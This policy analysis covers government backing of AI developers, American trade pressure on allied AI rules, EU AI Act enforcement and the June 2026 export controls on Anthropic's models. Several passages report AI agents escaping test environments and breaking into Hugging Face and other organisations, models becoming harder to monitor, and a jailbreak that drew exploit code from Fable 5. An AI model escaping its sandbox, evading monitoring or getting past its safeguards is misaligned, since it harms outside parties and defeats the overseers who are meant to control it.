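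Being a national champion didn't protect Alibaba either. Its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in public, and soon afterwards his other company, Ant, had to cancel its share sale. A few months after the speech, in 2021, China's competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (then about $2.8 billion) for abusing its position in online shopping. Alibaba accepted the fine and thanked the regulator, whereas Anthropic sued the US government twice and won once.

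The Chinese state also owns small parts of some companies. Funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Z.ai in 2025. State bodies have taken stakes of around 1% in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. These stakes matter less for the money than for the board seat and information that may come with them. Government ownership of the leading American developers has so far only been discussed.

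### How China defends them abroad

In early 2025 several countries restricted DeepSeek's chatbot because of worries about data. Italy blocked it, South Korea suspended new downloads, and Australia banned it from government devices. China's foreign ministry objected that these countries were turning trade and technology into security issues. It also said the Chinese government would never order companies to collect data illegally.

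The larger dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce answers like the ones it gets back. This can cost far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Developers often distill their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

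In talks with the United States that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The method is common and not in itself illegal, but that didn't entitle the companies to break the terms they had agreed to. One US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the developers called it one of several reasons. The accusation concerns the companies' conduct and is not evidence that the Chinese government directed them.

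China gave its AI developers verbal support in these disputes, much less than it gave Huawei when Sweden banned the company's equipment and Ericsson lost Chinese contracts. One likely reason is that the AI developers have less to lose abroad than Huawei. Many of them release their models openly, so foreign users can keep running a downloaded copy even where the official app is banned.

### Where each country stands

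| Level of closeness | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial diplomacy | Yes, through export packages that had no proven sales by July 2026 | Yes, through diplomatic protests against bans |
| Championing | Strong in policy documents, with tariffs as the threat | Strong at home since 2017, mostly verbal abroad for AI developers |
| Dependence on contracts | Partial, and small compared with company revenue | Partial, through public funds and state customers |
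| Compulsion | Occasional and disputed, with some success for a company in court | Routine, with little chance of a successful challenge |
| Ownership | Proposals only | Small stakes in some companies |

China is further along the scale, mainly because its companies cannot realistically refuse government demands. The United States has moved towards compulsion faster. In July 2025 its policy was to remove obstacles for AI companies, and within a year it had excluded one developer from defence work and delayed another's product. It did most of this through discretionary decisions that a president can make or reverse in a day.

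A host country can therefore assume that a Chinese company will obey Beijing, and can decide in advance where to use that company's models. An American company may resist its government, and may even win in court. But that could take months, as it did for Anthropic, and a foreign hospital or ministry that had lost access to a model could not wait that long.

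## Allied regulation under pressure since 2025

Since 2025 Washington has pressed its allies hard over digital rules, but seldom over AI safety. Most of its threats have concerned taxes on American technology companies, competition law or online content. These threats could still weaken AI rules, because each one that Washington carries out makes retaliation seem more likely to regulators deciding whether to enforce those rules.

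### American threats and European decisions

Much of the pressure fell on the EU.

| Date | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Trump's memorandum threatens tariffs over digital taxes, fines and rules | The Commission drops a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI |
| April 2025 | The US mission in Brussels objects to the draft code of practice for AI models | The Commission keeps working on the code |
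| July and August 2025 | A joint trade statement promises to prevent "unjustified digital trade barriers" | The Commission publishes the code, and duties for general-purpose models start on schedule |
| September 2025 | Trump threatens a Section 301 case over a fine on Google | The Commission fines Google €2.95 billion under competition law |
| November 2025 | The Commerce Secretary links lower steel tariffs to changes in EU digital rules | The Commission has proposed the Digital Omnibus five days earlier |
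| December 2025 | The Trade Representative threatens European service companies, and the State Department bars five Europeans from the country | The Commission fines the social network X €120 million under its online content law |
| July 2026 | Members of Congress call for a Section 301 case over competition and content laws | The Omnibus takes effect and delays the rules for high-risk AI |
| August 2026 | Washington renews its trade pressure, this time over supply-chain laws | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers on schedule and questions more than 30 companies |
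| October 2026 | Ambassador Andrew Puzder warns of retaliation over satellite spectrum | The AI Office questions OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents |
| December 2026 | No known response | The Commission reportedly prepares formal investigations of both companies |

The objection of April 2025 was the only one of these American moves specifically about a rule for AI models. Bloomberg reported that the US mission had argued against adopting the code of practice as drafted. The Commission published the code in July, and most of the large American developers signed it despite Washington's objection to the draft. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first signatories, along with France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Meta refused, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Companies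 had to obey the AI Act whether they signed or not, so signing added little to their obligations.

The visa bans of December 2025, which concerned online content, applied to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four people from European campaign groups. Dayen, writing in the left-wing magazine *The American Prospect*, argues that the bans seemed to work, because within weeks a draft EU telecoms law offered American technology companies a voluntary framework instead of binding rules. This is weak evidence, because the EU had already promised in the joint trade statement of August 2025 not to make online services pay network fees. Dayen also wrongly thought the EU was planning to "largely stop artificial intelligence regulation".

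The fine on Google is better evidence of pressure. The Commission had reportedly planned to announce it several days earlier, but the EU's trade commissioner delayed it during delicate talks with Washington. Trump threatened a Section 301 trade case as soon as the fine was announced, and ten months later American lawmakers were still asking for one. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, reports that their letter concerned the Digital Markets Act (which limits the market power of the largest platforms) and the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act.

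Puzder's warning had even less to do with AI safety. The Commission had proposed reserving part of the radio spectrum that connects phones directly to satellites for European companies, which would restrict access for Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to Meduza's *US threatens Europe with ‘devastating’ retaliation* (2026), Puzder said European companies "should be wary that it could happen". The spectrum plan openly favours European companies, much as the Asian cigarette barriers of the 1980s favoured domestic ones, so the United States has a much stronger complaint against it than against the AI Act.

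Giving way on one law has not ended the pressure. The EU had narrowed its environmental and human rights rules for supply chains after businesses complained. In August 2026, the US government said the changes did not go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

AI rules could easily become a target too. According to Dayen, the American consumer group Public Citizen analyzed what 12 trade associations with ties to large technology companies asked the Trade Representative to oppose. The associations objected to laws in 64 countries, including AI safety laws and laws that make AI companies show regulators their source code, which the AI Office can demand. In December 2025, the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said of American companies, "We're not going to allow that regulation to be outsourced."

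### Why Europe delayed its high-risk rules

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are used for certain sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants or helping the police. The rules for these systems are separate from the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, the European Commission gives a new date of 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

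Delaying the AI Act suited American companies. Nagrath (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* that Palantir supplies police software in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, and that 13 of 20 key suppliers of health-care AI in Europe are based in the United States. The timing also looks suspicious. In September 2025 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed a delay, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later, after more American threats, the Commission proposed one.

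But Virkkunen had also insisted in September that technical standards must be ready and national authorities in place, and they weren't. The high-risk rules require a system to be accurate and robust, for example, and companies rely on standards to know what that means in practice. The European standards bodies had missed their deadline. These gaps would have made a delay tempting under any American president.

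More than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also called for a pause in July 2025, asking for two years. European concern about competitiveness predated the second Trump administration. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen promises to pursue digital policy focused on competitiveness* describes written answers that Virkkunen gave the European Parliament the following month, two weeks before the American election.

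The Omnibus fits these European motives better than American ones. It left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, though these fall most heavily on American developers. It put the AI Office in charge of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of those built into very large online platforms, many of which are American. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, a few months after a scandal over such images made with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI. If the Commission had mainly been trying to please Washington, it would probably have done nearly the opposite.

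American pressure may still have made the delay more attractive. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises *New York Times* reporting based on interviews with more than 20 people about AI policy. The newspaper found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act and that a lack of staff and money had hampered its enforcement. The commissioners had also not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, because of the possible "economic and geopolitical costs" if other countries did not follow. American retaliation could be one such cost.

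The Commission dropped the liability law in February 2025, in the same week that the US vice president, JD Vance, attacked excessive AI regulation in a speech in Paris. The timing is misleading, because the law had been stuck for more than two years and the Commission must have planned the withdrawal before Vance spoke.

### Europe's own champions

The most serious attempt to remove binding rules for general-purpose models from the AI Act came from inside Europe. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. France and Germany wanted to protect their own developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was lobbying for Mistral and held shares in it.

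The three governments failed to remove the binding duties. But only a few models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, seemed at the time to exceed the final law's threshold for the strictest duties. The law's exemptions for open models also suited Mistral, which was known for releasing such models. In February 2024, while the law was awaiting final approval, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it. Several members of the European Parliament were angry that Mistral had talked to them so much about European independence while negotiating with an American company.

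These events weaken the idea that European regulators would enforce strict AI rules if Washington left them alone. They also show that foreign pressure on the EU has local support, since Mistral and Meta have both wanted lighter rules. Washington can also use Mistral as leverage against the EU, much as China used Airbus by holding up aircraft orders. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named Mistral among the European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States.

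### The AI Office begins to ask questions

A regulation on how the AI Office gets access to models, appoints experts and hears companies before fining them took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Office gained its enforcement powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that by 26 August the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most of the questions concerned safety and copyright. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls such requests a preliminary step to a possible investigation.

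The most serious questions were about AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic said its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Google reported a similar incident in September. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI had also failed to file an incident report that the AI Act required after its models escaped in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

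OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

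Many in Europe find this too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. An open letter from several campaign and research groups asked the EU to check companies' claims instead of relying on what they declare. That would take more people, and according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

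The pace is not unusual for the EU, though. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, that December. If it opens the AI cases in December 2026, it will have taken the same four months, despite a much more hostile administration in Washington. The Commission took two more years to fine X, so a long wait for a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would not by itself show that it was afraid.

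### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, and that its drafters had never imagined agents escaping from a test. He thought it was a stretch to say that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service.

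The Commission told Soares that a company must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. An anonymous official described a narrower approach to Euronews, saying the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

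The Act's text partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that hacks a real company is plainly operating in real conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to attack Hugging Face. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market. An escape during testing does not fit that design well.

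A model that a company only uses internally may not be exempt from the Act either. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that OpenAI's technical report identified an "internal-only research model" as having played the broadest confirmed part in the Hugging Face attack. Andrš warns companies not to assume that internal models are outside the Act. Its preamble suggests that a provider's purely internal use of its own model is exempt only if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

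The Commission may have a safer argument that doesn't depend on where testing ends. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in Europe, so they already have to manage systemic risks. Both also signed the code of practice, which commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident and to report it. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the escapes as evidence that the companies had assessed risks badly during internal research. The companies could reply that their duty to manage systemic risks applies only to the models they have released.

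This dispute makes American influence harder to detect. If the Commission drops the cases, it can give a respectable legal reason, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether that was the real one. If it goes ahead with an uncertain legal case against two American companies, that will be fairly good evidence that Washington has not deterred it.

### Washington's response so far

The US government does not appear to have responded publicly to the planned investigations by 6 December. Bloomberg had reported them only two days earlier, but the AI Office's questions to the two companies had been public since mid-October. Puzder threatened European companies that same month over satellites, so Washington was willing to make threats.

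One possible reason for the administration's silence is that American officials were asking similar questions. On 14 October, the day Euronews reported on the AI Office's requests, the US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny. This would have made it awkward for the administration to call the European questions an attack on American business. The administration was also still fighting Anthropic in court and had little reason to defend it.

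The silence may be because the AI Act has not yet produced a fine. Trump threatened retaliation after the fine on Google, and the visa bans came less than three weeks after the fine on X.

The Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress in November may have made enforcement a little less risky. Brussels hoped it would weaken Trump's resistance to international AI rules, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. But the president can impose tariffs under Section 301 without a vote in Congress, and the AI Office had already sent its first questions more than two months before the election.

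### Do the rules fall mainly on Americans?

Nagrath, who writes for ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, argues that American companies pay most of the cost of complying with the AI Act, while their Chinese competitors can spend the money on research or on customers elsewhere. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably passed the Act's threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and only one is European. American chatbots have more than 95% of Europe's chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones have 0.03%.

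Nagrath also objects to fines based on a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and its AI business was expected to bring in about $13 billion a year. A fine of 3% of turnover would be about $8.5 billion, or 65% of its expected AI revenue. Nagrath cites a maximum fine of 7%, but that applies to banned uses of AI, not to model developers' duties.

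These figures show that the burden on American companies is real, but not that the EU discriminates against them. American companies sell most of the AI that Europeans use, so they would bear most of the cost of any rule about it. The Commission has consistently rejected the charge that its digital laws single out Americans, and its requests in August also went to European and Asian companies. European companies also face fines based on turnover. In 2016 the Commission fined the German truck maker Daimler about €1 billion for its part in a cartel. The AI Act can be proportionally harsher on small developers, because a company with sales of €100 million could face a fine of €15 million, which is 15% of its sales.

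The complaint about diversified companies applies somewhat to Microsoft and Google, but hardly at all to OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn nearly all their money from AI.

A better American argument is that Europeans placed the threshold where it would spare their own companies. The French and German lobbying of 2023 makes that suspicion reasonable. But computing power is also a plausible, though crude, sign that a model is dangerous, and one European company has now probably passed the threshold. It is harder to tell from the planned investigations whether regulators treat American and European companies equally. Both companies to be investigated are American, but both had disclosed serious break-ins, and no European developer is publicly known to have had a comparable incident.

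### Canada's tax

Canada is the clearest example of a government yielding to an American threat. Its digital services tax would have taken 3% of the revenue that the largest technology companies earned from Canadian users. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later, Canada announced that it would rescind it. Its finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said this would let negotiations "make vital progress".

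Canada sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States, so it conceded, much as Hirschman's theory would predict. It got little in return. Talks resumed, but Trump ended them again in October over a television advertisement, and Dayen noted that the promised progress had still not come by early 2026.

None of this concerned AI safety. Canada's AI bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Parliament's session ended after Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation. Trump had not yet taken office, and the bill had already met strong criticism in Canada. In June 2025, Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country would put less emphasis on regulation. The American example probably influenced that choice, but no threat is known to have influenced it.

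### Britain's missing bill

Before the 2024 election, the British Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June they delayed it by at least another year, this time to write a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which had caused a long fight between the government and British artists.

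The first delay is the best evidence in these four cases that American policy weakened an ally's AI safety rules. But the account of it comes from anonymous Labour sources, who described a wish to keep AI companies in Britain more than a fear of punishment. In September 2025 the two governments signed a Tech Prosperity Deal, and American companies promised to invest about £31 billion in Britain. Hirschman's influence effect can work through incentives like these, without any threat.

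Britain refused to give up its 2% digital services tax in the trade deal of May 2025, and the technology secretary denied that the government had traded it away in the later technology deal. In December Washington suspended the technology deal, reportedly out of frustration over the tax, food standards and Britain's online safety rules. The tax already raised revenue, which gave the government a reason to defend it, whereas few voters would notice if an AI law was never passed.

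### South Korea's two kinds of law

South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024 that took effect in January 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) compares it to the EU's because both regulate AI as a product. But South Korea's law is much milder. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. American companies had little reason to fight it. South Korea also has its own developers to protect, such as Naver and LG, and its start-ups had asked for more time.

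The United States fought much harder against a planned South Korean law to limit the market power of large online platforms. South Korea's governing party postponed the law in 2025, during negotiations over American tariffs. In a joint statement that November, South Korea promised that its digital laws, including those on platform regulation, would not discriminate against American companies or create "unnecessary barriers" for them. An American official then attacked a separate South Korean measure, aimed largely at deepfakes, as censorship that "endangers tech cooperation".

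The next dispute was over data protection. Coupang, an online retailer based in the United States with most of its customers in South Korea, suffered a large data breach in 2025. Republican lawmakers objected to the South Korean investigation. According to the opinion article *Stand up for American businesses abroad* (Washington Examiner, 2026), officials in Seoul then signalled that they would not discriminate against American companies. The article repeats Coupang's claim that the breach affected about 3,000 accounts, but South Korean investigators put the number at more than 33 million.

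### Where pressure changed the outcome

| Rule | Kind | Outcome | Evidence that American pressure mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's digital services tax | Tax | Dropped | Strong |
| Britain's digital services tax | Tax | Kept | Pressure failed |
| EU fine on Google | Competition | Imposed | Moderate, for a delay of days |
| South Korea's platform law | Competition | Postponed | Strong |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | AI safety | On schedule | Pressure had no visible effect |
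| EU rules for high-risk AI | AI uses | Delayed by 12 to 16 months | Weak, with good European explanations |
| Britain's AI bill | AI safety | Delayed | Moderate, at least for the first delay |
| Canada's AI bill | AI safety | Lapsed | None |
| South Korea's AI law | AI safety | In force without fines at first | None known |

American pressure worked best against Canada's tax and South Korea's platform law, where Washington tied a specific measure to a trade negotiation. It has not yet done the same with an AI safety law, so the survival of the EU's rules for general-purpose models doesn't show that they could withstand a similar threat. Such a threat would be more serious because European companies and ministries depend on American models and could lose access to them.

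It also seems easier to stop a law before it passes. South Korea's platform law and Britain's AI bill were still proposals, which a minister can postpone without a vote. The EU had already passed the AI Act, so to spare American developers it would have had to amend the law publicly, with the agreement of Parliament and the member states. Canada's tax is the exception because it was already law, though Ottawa dropped it the day before the first payments were due.

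Even a country that has signed a trade deal with the United States can act when the harm is obvious. Indonesia and Malaysia had accepted American terms on digital trade, but in January 2026 they became the first countries to block Grok, after its users made sexual deepfakes of real people. Most risks that AI safety laws address have no such visible victims yet, so a government that enforces those laws will find it harder to explain to voters why it is risking a tariff.

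## Safety coordination between states since 2025

The US government pressed Canada and South Korea over particular laws they had passed or planned. In June 2026, all American allies lost access at once to two of Anthropic's models, regardless of their rules on AI.

### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

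Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

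The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, including the openly released Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said the company had not taken Amazon's warning seriously.

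An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, but the order singled out foreigners because the department was using export law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That law gives the department no general power to recall an unsafe product. Export experts told Reuters that even this use of the law was doubtful, because customers reach a model remotely and nobody ships it abroad.

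Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations, all American, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and work with it on protocols for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

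A source told Axios in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* that a common measure of jailbreak severity might have prevented the episode. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The measure would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes and how easily other people could discover the method. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on what it adds to existing tools. Two governments would need a similar scale to agree on when to withdraw a model.

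### What allies lost and what they asked for

British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and lost access to it without warning, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to gain access to Mythos 5 under a deal with Anthropic. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the deal had taken weeks to negotiate and the EU lost its access within days.

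Britain spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told the *Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one. People familiar with the matter expected him to lift the ban for everyone instead of favouring one country, and he did so for Fable 5.

The European Commission reacted mildly and threatened no retaliation. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns and called them "a shared challenge", according to Euronews (2026). He also said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The Star's *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026) reports that the Commission saw further proof that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The Commission objected to the exclusion of allies but did not dispute that a government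 might sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model.

Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States held a "kill-switch" over essential technologies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Fried reports that a French government advisory council used the same phrase and called digital technology "fundamentally an instrument of power". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to diversify afterwards.

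The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. The other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" with the United States, Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026). The leaders discussed exempting some "trusted partners" from President Trump's ban on Anthropic's AI models, according to diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). These partners could be countries or companies, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron planned to push for European access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

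The ban ended two weeks later, on conditions that concerned only Anthropic's conduct. Allied diplomacy therefore probably contributed little, though private conversations between leaders may have helped.

The cut-off followed a report from one American company about another, whereas allies had mostly thought one might follow a quarrel with Washington. That should make it a weaker reason for them to regulate American developers leniently. If a country faces a 10% chance of losing the models whatever it does, dropping a safety rule would not reduce that risk, and only the extra risk created by enforcement should count. But a deliberate threat to cut off an ally is more believable now that Washington has shown it can do so in an evening.

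A commercial contract offers little protection, since Anthropic can't promise anything on behalf of the Commerce Department. Researchers at the University of Surrey advised Britain to negotiate government-to-government guarantees of access instead. These would protect Britain better than a contract, but the American trade promises of 2025 suggest that they might not hold in the next dispute.

### The Paris and New Delhi summits

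Formal diplomacy on AI safety began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, where the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models. At a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised to publish how they handled severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks within limits each had set for itself.

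The Paris summit of February 2025 was mostly about the opportunities of AI. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, including China, India, Japan, Canada and most of the EU. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

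Britain's government gave a very different reason, saying the statement was too vague about global governance and said too little about national security. Critics suspected that it wanted to please Washington, which it denied. The official reason is somewhat credible, because people who worried about dangerous models also found the statement weak, and Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". American policy was not the only reason safety became a lower priority, since France, the host, announced €109 billion of AI investment on its own soil.

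A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration, and this time the United States and Britain joined China in signing. The declaration contained only voluntary measures, and the United States could sign because doing so committed it to almost nothing. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit: "We totally reject global governance of AI." Leading companies promised to publish statistics on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Both would be useful, but neither limits what a company may build, which the Seoul promises at least tried to do.

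### From safety institutes to measurement

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a forum for government testers, in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its members included Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Kenya, but not China.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. They dropped the word "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. The new name also describes a narrower task. Members compare ways of testing models, and each government decides which results are bad enough to act on.

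The change may have kept the United States as a member, since an administration that rejects global governance can still support better measurement. Much of the practical work has survived, including joint tests. One in 2025 examined whether AI agents leaked data, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' next meeting, in July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

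### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 scientists assess the evidence on AI, much as the IPCC does for climate change, and governments use the Dialogue to discuss what to do. Neither can make binding decisions, and both exclude military uses of AI.

The United States still objected to the panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN. Many American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with China and Russia.

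The dialogue first met in July 2026, a week after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic. Chatham House had warned that the dialogue faced an "impossible balancing act", because AI risks cross borders but no system for managing them can work without the United States and its companies. Chatham House advised other countries to use the meeting to build cooperation among themselves, and to use the panel's first report to agree on the facts. The panel has no right to inspect a model, so it must rely on what developers and testers choose to make public.

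### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies, held one round of official talks on AI in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Contact on AI then stopped. In July 2025, three days after President Trump published his AI Action Plan, China made its own bid for leadership by proposing a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai.

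The freeze ended when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and he and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings. The two presidents signed nothing. Trump described the guardrails he and Xi had discussed as "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*.

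China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that US and Chinese officials discussed AI again in September, during trade consultations. That month Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Before their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

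These talks went further than anything the United States and China had agreed on AI since 2024. But the treasury secretary led the American side, and the May summit also covered sales of Nvidia's chips to China. When the same officials negotiate over tariffs, chips and safety, either side can withhold cooperation on safety to win concessions on tariffs or chips.

| Agreement or vote | United States | China | American allies | What it commits them to |
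|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Most signed, Britain refused | General principles |
| Renamed network of institutes, December 2025 | Member | Not a member | Nine of the ten members | Shared methods of testing |
| UN vote on the scientific panel, February 2026 | Against | In favour | Many in favour | Considering its advice |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Most signed | Voluntary measures |
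| G7 summit in Evian, June 2026 | Agreed | Not a member | Agreed | Sharing evaluations and common standards |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Not involved | Warnings after serious incidents |

### Safety findings as secrets

A model that finds software flaws can help both defenders and attackers. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. A report on which systems Mythos can break into is therefore both a safety finding and intelligence, and a government has good reason to want to get it first and keep it from others.

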